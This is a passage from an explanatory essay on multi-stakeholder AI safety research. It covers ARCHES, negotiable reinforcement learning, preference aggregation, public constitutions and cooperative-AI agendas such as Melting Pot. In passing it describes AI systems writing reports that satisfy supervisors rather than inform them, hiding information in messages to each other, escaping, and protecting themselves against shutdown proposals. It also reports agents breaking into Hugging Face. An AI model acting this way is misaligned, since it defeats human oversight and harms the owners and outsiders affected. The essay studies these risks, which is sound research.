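Critch and Krueger then argue that people are fragile because they need oxygen, clean water, complicated food and a narrow range of temperatures and air pressures, whereas machines already work on the seabed and on Mars. Suppose human life depends on twenty such conditions, and an unplanned transformation of the Earth has a 90 per cent chance of leaving each one intact. If the chances are independent, the probability that all twenty survive is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, and developers would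 not choose a transformation at random. Critch and Krueger accept that coordinated effort would reduce the danger, but say nobody has a theory of how much effort is enough.

### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger organised their agenda around delegation because they found it unclear what it would mean for a system to be "aligned" with several people who disagree. They thought successful delegation required people to be able to understand how a system works and what it will do (comprehension), tell it what to do (instruction), and keep or regain command when comprehension and instruction fail (control). For example, a farmer with an irrigation program should be able to predict what it will do in a frost, tell it which fields matter most, and close the valves by hand if it floods the fields.

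The table below extends this example to the four combinations in ARCHES. In each combination's name, the first word gives the number of human stakeholders and the second gives the number of AI systems. An institution can count as one stakeholder if it is united enough for a system to treat it like a single person.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One stakeholder** | Single/single: a farmer uses one program to water her fields | Single/multi: she also uses separate programs for her drones and harvesters, which must keep out of each other's way |
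| **Several stakeholders** | Multi/single: ten farms share a reservoir, and one program divides the water | Multi/multi: each farm on a river has its own program, and they all draw from the river |

Even if every program on the river does exactly what its owner wants, the river may still run dry. Better single/single delegation could even empty it sooner, because each program would be better at getting water for its owner.

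Critch and Krueger doubted that people could avoid this by keeping a powerful technology in the hands of one group with one system. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the creators, who had not been sure the system would work, might disagree about what to do with it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and competitors would try to build their own. They called this view the "multiplicity thesis".

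Critch and Krueger considered the hopeful view that people would coordinate by ordinary political means. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which competing traders' algorithms interacted, happened much faster than governments could negotiate a treaty. Critch and Krueger did not claim to know which precedent AI would follow. They recommended preparing technical solutions in advance, because waiting would be dangerous if the hopeful view was wrong.

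Critch and Krueger also distinguished the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Studying one person with one system should help researchers understand the harder cases. But if a company sells the resulting product to a million customers, it creates a multi/multi situation that its engineers may never have studied. They compared this to half of humanity suddenly being able to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

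The ARCHES argument shows that single/single delegation isn't enough. It is less convincing on the need for technical research, because diplomats negotiated the Montreal Protocol without any new theory of delegation. Christiano later gave a more specific version of the hopeful view in a reply to Critch, arguing that well-aligned advisers would warn their owners and help them reach agreements.

### Conditions that make a disaster more likely

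ARCHES puts risks into two tiers according to how close they are to extinction. The first tier covers deployments of prepotent AI that humanity could not survive. Critch and Krueger divide these by what the developers knew and wanted. There may be no single responsible team, for example if one group's system picks up a missing ability from another group's open-source code. A team may fail to recognise that its system is prepotent or misaligned. The system may escape, or thieves may release it. Somebody may also deploy it on purpose, out of malice, indifference or confusion.

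The second tier is hazardous social conditions that make such a deployment more likely. One is a development race, which increases almost every risk in the first tier because hurried teams check less and protect their systems badly. Another is economic displacement, which leaves people with nothing to trade for their own survival. Critch later turned this process into the story of the production web.

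A third condition is enfeeblement. People who leave most physical and mental work to machines may lose the abilities they need to manage dangerous technology. Critch and Krueger suggested tracking abilities such as attention span, literacy and numeracy to detect any decline. The last condition is a breakdown in discussion of the danger, through false alarms, party politics, secrecy or association with science fiction. They proposed no technical research on this and left it to social scientists.

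ARCHES discusses each of the four gaps in the early agendas. For example, deliberate deployment covers the most extreme misuse, and displacement is a structural risk. However, Critch and Krueger considered only human extinction, so misuse such as defrauding pensioners was outside their subject.

### The 29 directions

The directions are spread unevenly across the kinds of delegation.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
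|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single/single** | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| **Single/multi** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| **Multi/single** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Multi/multi** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Twenty of the 29 directions concern a single stakeholder, partly because Critch and Krueger put each direction in the simplest category where it was useful. For example, they listed transparency under single/single delegation, although a group of owners would also benefit from it.

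For one stakeholder with several systems, ARCHES proposed using AI systems as middle managers that write reports a person can read. If each manager can supervise ten others, three levels below the owner can cover 1,000 systems. But a system might learn to write reports that satisfy people instead of informing them. Messages between AI systems might also hide information, as in Taylor and colleagues' example of the cat pictures.

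Another single/multi direction is "purpose inheritance", which asks whether systems that an AI system creates will keep its purpose. Soares and Fallenstein had studied a system that deliberately builds a more intelligent successor, but Critch and Krueger also included systems created by accident. The risk of losing the purpose grows with each generation. If each has a 99 per cent chance of passing it on, the chance that it survives 100 generations is about 37 per cent.

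ARCHES names problems with controlling several systems but no research direction for solving them. A command that safely shuts down one system may be dangerous when it reaches all of them at once, just as a hospital can manage safely when one doctor is out sick but not when all of them are. A partial shutdown could be even worse. If air traffic controllers stop work, for example, someone must make sure that pilots stay on the ground.

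When several people share one system, they may need to discuss its faults without the system observing the discussion. A committee member might hesitate to suggest switching it off if it could learn of the proposal and protect itself. Besides ordinary security, Critch and Krueger suggested designing the system to ignore private discussions even if it saw them, using mathematics that other researchers had developed to stop programs from discriminating unfairly. But if the system ignored what it saw, the committee might never notice a leak. The proposal also conflicts with another of their research directions, which calls for systems that model how a committee deliberates so that they can fill in details it left out. Critch and Krueger acknowledged this conflict but did not resolve it.

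ARCHES also called for research on shared control over whether a system runs at all. Two institutes that each fear the other's recklessness could give each other a say in how they use a new technology. It is hard to decide how many people it should take to stop a system. If each of ten owners can stop it alone, and each does so by mistake on 2 per cent of days, it stops on about 18 per cent of days. If all ten must agree to stop it, one reckless owner can keep a dangerous system running.

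For many stakeholders with many systems, Critch and Krueger proposed working out how much computing power and other resources a group would need to build prepotent AI. Governments could then require groups above a threshold to register and accept audits, just as American farm rules apply above a certain size. They predicted that some groups would stay just below the threshold. The EU's AI Act later adopted a similar threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the EU did not derive this number from a theory of prepotence.

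Another multi/multi research direction concerns how people could keep a place in an economy of machines that can show each other their code. Programs like FairBot cooperate when they can prove that the other party will cooperate, but nobody can supply such a proof about a human mind. Machines might therefore trade with each other and leave people out. Critch and Krueger suggested using a computer model of a person's decisions in place of code. This would help only if the model predicted the person well and the other party trusted it.

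ARCHES predicted that many of these tools would reduce the pressure to race, because competitors who can share control of one system have less reason to build rival ones. It noted that antitrust law might make sharing control difficult. Six years later, subscribers sued AI companies over a slowdown.

### Where ARCHES put the earlier agendas

Critch and Krueger compared ARCHES with all four documents of 2014–2016. They wrote that both of MIRI's agendas and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" do "not directly address alignment or delegation for AI systems serving multiple stakeholders". They placed "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" close to their section on single/single delegation. Critch had co-written that agenda, so he was partly describing the limits of his own work.

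ARCHES treated the article by Russell and colleagues differently, because its proposed research on law and ethics could be read as work on many stakeholders. ARCHES contrasted the focus on accidents in "Concrete Problems" with its own interest in deliberate deployment and hazardous social conditions. It also found no direct discussion of existential risk in any of the four.

ARCHES called alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent systems into society, and said that more complicated arrangements would probably fail without it. It did not present the early work as a mistake, but disagreed about timing. Solutions for several people and systems might be needed soon after alignment was solved, so researchers could not wait to start on them.

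### A machine with two owners

Critch had begun to work on one of these problems three years earlier, when he asked in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) how a machine should act for two people who have different goals and different beliefs. MIRI, where he was then a research fellow, announced the result as a contribution to the theory of conflict resolution.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that if the principals share the same beliefs, such a policy gives each one's interests a fixed weight and maximises the weighted total. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that fixed weights no longer work if the beliefs differ. The machine must judge each principal's benefit by that principal's own beliefs, and change the weights as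 it observes the world:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the principal gave to what happened.

Suppose two farms share an irrigation program that starts by giving each owner's interests a weight of 0.5. The first owner thought the chance of rain was 0.9, and the second thought it was 0.1. It rains. The first weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the second 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1 after scaling them to add up to 1, so the program now gives the first owner's interests nine times as much weight as the second's. If both make the same forecasts for the next day and it rains again, the weights become about 0.988 and 0.012.

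Critch and Russell use a cake to explain why both owners would want this. To both Alice and Bob, a whole cake is worth 30, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If a robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer the second policy because it works like a bet that each expects to win.

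The rule for changing weights produces this policy. When the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight rises to 0.9, so giving her all of it counts as 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it counts as 20. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy, because it values each option the same for both colours.

If the cake turns out to be green, Alice gets nothing and would now much rather have half. The deal was good only according to the beliefs she held before she knew the colour. If the shared machine were a powerful AI system, she might permanently lose most of her influence over it, and she might stop cooperating or build her own system. Critch and Russell noted that such contracts could help negotiations only if the principals were still willing to honour them after their implicit bets had been settled.

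Before they see the cake, Alice and Bob expect a total benefit of 54 from the bet, but it always delivers 30, because one person gets the whole cake and the other gets nothing. Splitting the cake delivers 40. An outsider who thinks the two colours are equally likely would therefore expect both people to do worse by betting. Critch and Russell's definition of Pareto-optimality uses each principal's own beliefs, even though Alice and Bob cannot both be right.

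The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and do not intervene once the machine is running. Real owners might lie about their beliefs and would probably keep intervening. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this type and studied it in a simple environment.

Critch mainly wanted to prevent races. If two countries cannot agree on how a joint AI system should behave, each may rush to build its own. They can more easily agree on a system that both expect to benefit from. Armstrong and colleagues had shown that a race becomes safer as the teams care less about who wins, and joint ownership might have this effect. But persuading two governments to share a system also means persuading the one that loses influence to leave it running.

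### Critch's ranking of research areas

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (late 2020), Critch gave ten existing fields scores out of 10, which he called entirely subjective. In the table below, "zero" means that a field does not need a human stakeholder, and a high neglect score means that few people work on the field relative to its importance.

| Research area | Simplest setting | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
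|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robustness to unfamiliar data** | Zero/single | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Agent foundations** | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| **Multi-agent reinforcement learning** | Zero/multi | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Preference learning** | Single/single | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Minimising side effects** | Single/single | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Human-robot interaction** | Single/single | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| **Interpretability** | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
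| **Fairness** | Multi/single | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| **Computational social choice** | Multi/single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| **Accountability** | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The three fields that involve several human stakeholders average 7 for helpfulness, compared with 4.75 for the four single/single fields. Topics from the early agendas score low, including robustness and side effects, which were two of the five concrete problems. Agent foundations, MIRI's main subject, gets only 3, although Critch gave it the highest score of all for educational value. Involving more AI systems was not enough to earn a field a high score either. Critch feared that multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems together, would mostly help companies run fleets of fast-moving machines, and might teach machines to cooperate in ways that excluded people.

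Critch thought computer scientists could help most by preparing for governance demands, his term for social and political pressure for AI to have certain effects on society. A company can dismiss a demand for fair or accountable AI more easily if the necessary methods are ten years away than if researchers have already published methods that work. He therefore valued research on fairness and social choice, which few people regarded as protection against extinction.

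He also explained why small individual risks matter at the scale of a society. Suppose people carry out some AI operation a million times, and each operation could independently cause a catastrophe. To have even a 55 per cent chance of avoiding any catastrophe, each operation must be about 99.99994 per cent safe.

Critch's low scores for robustness and preference learning depend on a forecast about industry. Companies cannot sell products that fail in unfamiliar conditions, so he expected them to work on robustness whether or not anyone worried about extinction. He also expected that preference learning, which teaches a system what a person wants, would no longer be neglected by 2030. On this view, a researcher who helps one user instruct one system mostly speeds up work that companies would have paid for anyway. *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*,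 a Future of Life Institute interview about ARCHES, discusses which alignment problems he expected industry to solve by itself.

Some readers objected to how Critch scored and ranked the research fields. One alignment researcher agreed that existing incentives were fairly strong but still put the risk of existential catastrophe from failed intent alignment at about 10 per cent, and so would not have ranked governance problems so far above intent alignment. Another reader objected that a low score could mean either that a field did little or that it did much good and much harm. Critch's score of 3 for agent foundations had the second meaning, because he considered the field essential to AI safety but open to abuse.

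Critch was right that companies would put great effort into learning what users want, and training on human preferences became a standard way to build chatbots. But the effort has not solved the problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent this. Profit gives a developer a reason to fix failures that customers notice, but it may give less reason to fix rare failures that harm someone else.

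### Preference training as a vote

Companies that train one model for millions of people have had to combine those people's preferences, intentionally or not. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a program gives each answer a score that fits the comparisons, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers with high scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree for reasons the data doesn't record, this method follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which favours the option that wins the most comparisons against all the others.

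Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. Every pair comes up equally often.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B wins** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **C wins** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of people consider A the best answer. If the developer had not included C, which nobody prefers to B, A would have won. The choice of which answers to compare can therefore decide the result. People who supply comparisons also have a reason to lie, because if A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A wins.

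Developers adopted the Borda count by accident, though it is a respectable voting rule and choosing an answer that most people find acceptable may be sensible. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose a rule deliberately, after deciding whose opinions to collect and in what form. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues found that common ways of fitting scores can fail even a very basic test. When the program must base its scores on a limited set of features, it may rank one answer above another that everybody prefers.

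A vote also gives little information about how much people care. Suppose 60 per cent of users gain 1 unit from one policy, and 40 per cent gain 10 units from another. The majority's choice gives an average benefit of 0.6, and the other gives 4, almost seven times as much. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang studied the worst such ratio that a training method can produce, assuming that people choose less consistently when they care less. With standard methods, the ratio can be arbitrarily large under some ways of picking the pairs to compare. A method that treats training as a game between possible policies guarantees the lowest bound on the ratio that any method can. These results cover worst cases, so they don't show that present chatbots serve the average user badly.

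### Asking the public

Some developers have asked people directly what rules AI models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic selected statements with support across opinion groups, then trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on its own constitution. About half of the content of the two constitutions overlapped. The models did about equally well on language and math tests, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

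Selecting for agreement across groups protects minorities from being outvoted. A statement supported by 90 per cent of each of two groups scores 0.81, the product of the two figures, while one with 99 per cent support in one group and 50 per cent in the other scores only about 0.5. But selecting this way also excludes the questions that people most need to settle, such as whether to put the common good or individual liberty first, because statements about them divided the participants.

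In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. The participants mostly agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of the ones they disagreed with. In both projects the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. In ARCHES's terms, members of the public helped to instruct the system but gained no control over it.

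Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people with different opinions find a position they could share. They tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a political question. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a voting rule to choose one. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion.

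The Habermas Machine comes close to two of Critch and Krueger's multi/single directions, which are modelling a committee's deliberation and finding plans that all its members can accept. It also has the danger they saw in both, since a system that can predict which wording will win people over could be used to manipulate them. 56 per cent is only a modest lead over mediators who were not trained professionals. The groups also only had to agree on a text, whereas Alice and Bob had to divide something that one of them would lose.

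### The thinly studied cells

Of the cases with several stakeholders, researchers have made the most progress on instructing a single system. They can now identify which voting rule a training method follows, and they have collected public views at a useful scale. Control by several stakeholders has advanced much less. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. These evaluators may see more of what happens inside the companies, but seeing a danger would not by itself enable them to stop the system causing it.

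Even less work addresses the case with many people and many systems. Research on cooperation between AI systems covers part of it, but a public constitution applies to one developer's model, and the Habermas Machine serves one group at a time. Suppose two towns on the same river each hold a fair vote on how the program that manages its water should behave. Both programs could follow their instructions perfectly and still leave a third town downstream without water.

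## The cooperative AI agendas of 2019–2020 and their experiments

Two research agendas from about the same time as ARCHES studied how programs acting for different owners might reach a bargain or fail to. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) examines how powerful AI systems might end up threatening or fighting each other. Clifton worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which tries to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, and had begun posting the agenda in December 2019. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020), published a year later, examines how AI could help people and machines achieve more together. Seven of its eight authors worked at DeepMind. The paper gave the field of cooperative AI its name, which refers to research on AI systems and tools that help humans and machines find and keep jointly beneficial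 arrangements.

### Apples and a beam of light

Clifton distinguishes two reasons to defect in a social dilemma, greed and fear, and both apply to the developers in the two-developer table. Greed is a reason if defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating would (6 rather than 5). Fear is a reason if cooperating with a defector yields less than defecting would (0 rather than 1).

But a developer is careful or careless over many actions, not in a single move. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind studied dilemmas that consist of many small actions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In their game Gathering, two players move around a small grid and earn a point for each apple they collect. The apples grow back after a while. Each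 player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is out of the game for a short time. Hitting the other player earns no points.

When apples were plentiful, the programs mostly left each other alone. When apples were scarce, they learned to fire at each other much more often. As an invented example, say each player can pick at most four apples a minute. If ten grow each minute, removing the rival gains nothing and takes time. If only four grow, two players who share them get two each, but a player who removes the rival for a minute gets all four. Nobody had told the programs to be aggressive. They learned to be because removing the other player left more apples for them.

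Programs with larger neural networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, fired their beams more often in Gathering. In another game, Wolfpack, two wolves earned more if both were near the prey when one caught it, and there the larger networks cooperated more. Leibo and colleagues suggested that greater capacity helps a program learn whichever behaviour is harder, which is aiming the beam in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. These were tiny programs in simple games, so the results are weak evidence of how a modern AI system would behave, but they do count against the hope that programs will cooperate more simply because they learn better.

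David Manheim had meanwhile listed the ways in which several systems can fail together, in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, which he first posted in 2018. He started from a familiar problem with one system, which is that a measure often stops being useful once a program tries hard to raise it. Manheim argued that other agents make this worse, and he described five ways it can happen:

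- **Accidental steering:** several systems together push a situation somewhere that at least one of them did not expect, as the two bookshops' pricing programs did.
- **Coordination failure:** systems with compatible goals get in each other's way, like two delivery programs that send their vans into a narrow lane from opposite ends.
- **Adversarial misalignment:** an opponent finds situations that a system's model of the world handles badly, and steers it into them.
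- **Input spoofing and filtering:** an opponent feeds a system false information, or hides some of the true information.
- **Goal co-option:** an opponent takes over the system or changes what it is trying to achieve.

An engineer who tests one program by itself would miss all five failures. Manheim thought they were already happening, largely unnoticed. His list is a good catalogue of what can go wrong, but it does not explain why two capable systems that understand each other fairly well would still choose a damaging fight.

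### Why rational parties fight

Clifton took an explanation from the study of war. He was interested in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought the losses from failed bargains might grow massively with the abilities of the parties, which might be AI systems or people who use powerful AI tools.

Suppose countries A and B want a territory that each values at 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both would therefore do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states would fight when such bargains exist, and gave three answers.

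One obstacle was that some things cannot be divided. Clifton thought it the easiest to get around. If both countries trust a simulator in which A wins 60 per cent of the wars, they can run it once and give the whole territory to the winner. A then expects 60 and B expects 40, each 10 more than from a real war.

Private information is a harder problem. Suppose A is either strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 per cent chance. A knows which it is, but B does not. A strong A can expect 70 from a war and a weak A can expect 30, so neither will accept less. B makes one final offer. If it offers 70, A will accept in either case, and B keeps 30. If B offers only 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B can expect only 20 − 10 = 10. If q is the probability that A is strong, the low offer is better for B when

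70 × (1 − q) + 10 × q > 30,

which is true whenever q is below two thirds. With q at one half, the low offer brings B 40 on average, so B makes it, and half the time there is a war. Both sides are rational, and B knew the risk.

A strong A would like to tell B that it is strong, but a weak A would make the same claim, because it would gain 40 if B believed it. A could show its weapons, but this may help B counter them. According to the study notes *Chapter 3 Bargaining (Week 3 & 4)*, Fearon thought a state might even risk a wasteful war to signal that it will fight unless it gets a good deal.

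Now suppose the cost of war falls from 10 to 5. A strong A now needs 75, and B, which does not know A's strength, can expect 35 from fighting. No division of 100 satisfies both, so no settlement can guarantee peace. Clifton cites a more general result by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who showed that in games of this kind a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough. A technology that lowers the cost of war can therefore cause wars that would not otherwise happen.

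Fearon's remaining explanation is that a promise may not be credible. Suppose both sides know that A is weak today but will be strong next year. B can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting now. If B waits, A will be able to insist on at least 70, leaving B with at most 30. A would promise to let B keep 55 permanently, since A would then get 45 and can expect only 30 from a war today. But next year A will have an incentive to break the promise, so B attacks now. If one developer's systems were improving much faster than a rival's, the rival might reason in the same way.

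AI could help with both problems. Systems might inspect each other's workings, which would make it harder to bluff and easier to trust a promise. But the people who supervise AI systems may bargain less rationally than the agents in the models. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In experiments, people usually reject a very unfair share, even though accepting would leave them with more money.

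### Threats

Better commitments can also make things worse. Clifton illustrates this with a game in which a threatener demands something from a target.

| | Threatener makes a threat | Threatener does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | Target −5, threatener 5 | Both 0 |
| **Target refuses** | Target −10, threatener −2 | Both 0 |

Once the target has refused, the threatener would lose 2 by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. A target that expects the threatener to be rational will therefore refuse, so the threatener will not make the threat. This changes if the threatener can commit beforehand to carrying it out, for example by delegating the threat to a program that nobody can switch off. The target then loses 10 by refusing and only 5 by giving in, so it gives in and the threatener gains 5.

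The target can respond by committing never to give in. If it commits first and the threatener knows this, there is no point in threatening it. Each side therefore wants to commit before the other does. If both commit at about the same time, the threatener carries out its threat against a target that cannot yield, and they end up with −2 and −10. Clifton compares this "commitment race" to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each tries to throw out the steering wheel first. It is unclear whether transparency would help. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished, but transparency also gives each side more reason to commit, since throwing out the steering wheel does little good unless the other driver can see it.

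Clifton discusses two ways to limit the damage. Each party could commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. This works if both have the same split in mind. If one insists on half and the other on 60 per cent, both still carry out their threats, so he also suggests committing to a longer procedure of offers and counter-offers.

The other idea, which he credits to Tobias Baumann, is a surrogate goal. For example, a museum that cares about a painting could convince everyone that it cares just as much about a worthless copy. If the copy is slightly easier to destroy, a blackmailer will threaten the copy instead, and the museum loses nothing of value if the blackmailer carries out the threat. The museum still has to take these threats as seriously as before, so it doesn't save any money on ransoms. A blackmailer who sees through the pretence will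 also go back to threatening the painting.

Clifton warned that research on credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common. He also noted the argument that applying idealised models of rationality to Cold War strategy had done harm. The same discovery could help two parties sign a treaty or help one blackmail the other, and his agenda does not resolve this tension.

### Finding common interests

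Dafoe and colleagues started from the more optimistic observation that pure conflict is rare. There are 144 different games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four possible outcomes, and in the vast majority the players have at least some interest in common. Adding a third player nearly always makes cooperation possible, even if only between two players against the third.

AI researchers had nevertheless become famous for programs that win at chess, Go and poker, games of pure conflict in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues counted citations to see whether the field as a whole shared this focus. When machine-learning papers cited multi-agent research, around 10 to 15 per cent of those citations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. The team sorted the papers with keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma",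 so the figures are rough. Two-player games of pure conflict are mathematically convenient, which may explain their popularity better than a preference for rivalry does.

The agenda describes opportunities for cooperation along four dimensions. One is how far the parties' interests agree, and another is who the parties are. Self-driving cars that worked well with each other have struggled with human drivers who inch forward at junctions. A third is whose point of view the researcher takes. An engineer might help one car negotiate a busy junction, while a city planner wants traffic rules that work for everybody.

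The last dimension is the scope of the field. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a person and that person's machine "vertical" because the person's wishes take priority. They mostly leave this problem, alignment, to others. Their agenda focuses on "horizontal" problems between parties whose wishes all count, and it takes those wishes as given. They organise it by what the parties need to be able to do, whereas Critch and Krueger organised ARCHES by the number of people and systems.

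### Four capabilities

**Understanding** is the ability to take account of what others want, believe and will do. In the agenda's example, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problems C and D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row gets 1 for working on the same problem as Column, 0 for working alone on D and −0.1 for working alone on C. Row will therefore choose C only if it thinks Column is more than 52 per cent likely to do so. If Row knew what Column wanted, both would choose C and get what they want.

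One research problem is how a machine can learn people's preferences from their behaviour, for example how a self-driving car can tell that the driver beside it urgently needs to cross several lanes. This is harder when the other party gains by hiding its preferences. Understanding can also undermine cooperation. Two players who know exactly when a series of prisoner's dilemmas will end may reason backwards from the last round, where neither has a reason to cooperate, and decide to defect from the start.

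**Communication** helps when the parties understand the situation but need to coordinate their choices. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0, and one who hunts the stag alone gets −1.2. Each will hunt the stag only if they think the other is more than about 55 per cent likely to join in. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, both have a reason to hunt the stag.

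Talk achieves less when interests conflict. A country with a new disease may lose trade if it reports the outbreak, so it may stay silent. Dafoe and colleagues therefore want research on arrangements in which being honest is in everyone's interest. A well-known example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the object is worth to them. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest using cryptography to share information for one narrow purpose. For example, several hospitals could train a medical program together without showing each other their patients' records.

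**Commitment** is necessary when the parties understand each other perfectly but still have a reason to break their word. In the two-developer table, suppose A could bind itself to be careful if and only if B is careful. B would then get 5 for being careful and 1 for cutting safety, so the dilemma would be gone. An unconditional promise from A would fail, since B would get 6 by cutting safety. Conditional promises are hard to arrange, but some American states have made one through the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote once enough other states have made the same promise.

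Programs that read each other's code can make such promises in theory, as FairBot does, but only if the code really controls what the other party does. To check this, Clifton suggests trying zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a claim without revealing anything else. Dafoe and colleagues propose languages in which machines can write contracts, and secure hardware that could, for example, make tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors to serve as evidence after an accident. Most of these devices still require trust in a court, a reputation system or a manufacturer, but that may be progress if these are easier to check than the other party.

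**Institutions** are the rules, habits and authorities that change the game people are playing, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on or a government that enforces contracts. One research problem is whether people could state what they want from an institution and leave an AI system to design it. A program might find a better congestion charge than any committee could. But Dafoe and colleagues ask how much people value a voting system for its results and how much for its simplicity. If nobody can follow how a program counted the votes, the losers may not accept the count, even if it was fair.

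The agenda lists far more problems than it solves, with examples ranging from parking spaces to pandemics. Dafoe and his co-authors described the new field as a bet that specialists who rarely talked to each other would learn something from doing so. The field also needed a way to measure progress, since cooperation has no equivalent of chess ratings.

### Playing with strangers

Some of the same researchers built such a measure. Leibo, who had led the work on Gathering and co-written the 2020 agenda, presented it with a large group of colleagues in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). Programs that learn together often develop habits that work only with each other, so they look cooperative until one of them has to work with an unfamiliar partner.

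Melting Pot tests for this by placing programs among others they did not train with. A developer first trains a group of programs in one of about 20 game worlds. The researchers then put some of these programs into the same world with others that the researchers have trained themselves. There were more than 80 such combinations. The score is the average reward of the developer's programs, which are the majority in some tests and a minority that must adapt to the others in the rest.

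In one of the worlds, Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only if somebody cleans the river beside it. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player would rather pick apples while the others clean. The tests measure, for example, how a program performs alongside visitors who never clean.

Leibo and colleagues tried several standard learning methods, and versions that rewarded each program for the whole group's success. No method did well in every world, and performance in training was a poor guide to performance with strangers. Rewarding programs for the group's success helped in some worlds and hurt in others, where selfish strangers could exploit them.

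Melting Pot's scoring is a flawed measure of cooperation because it counts only the rewards of the programs being tested. Suppose one tested program joins six others that diligently clean the river. It can pick apples all day and earn 30, or help clean and earn 20, in which case each of the others earns 3 more. Helping reduces its own reward by 10 but adds 18 to the others' total, so the group gains 8. Melting Pot still gives the higher score to a program that never cleans. When the tested programs are the majority, shirking lowers their own average, so the score is closer to what most people mean by cooperation. A good result therefore shows that a program can succeed among unfamiliar programs, but not whether those programs benefit.

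### When cooperation hurts somebody else

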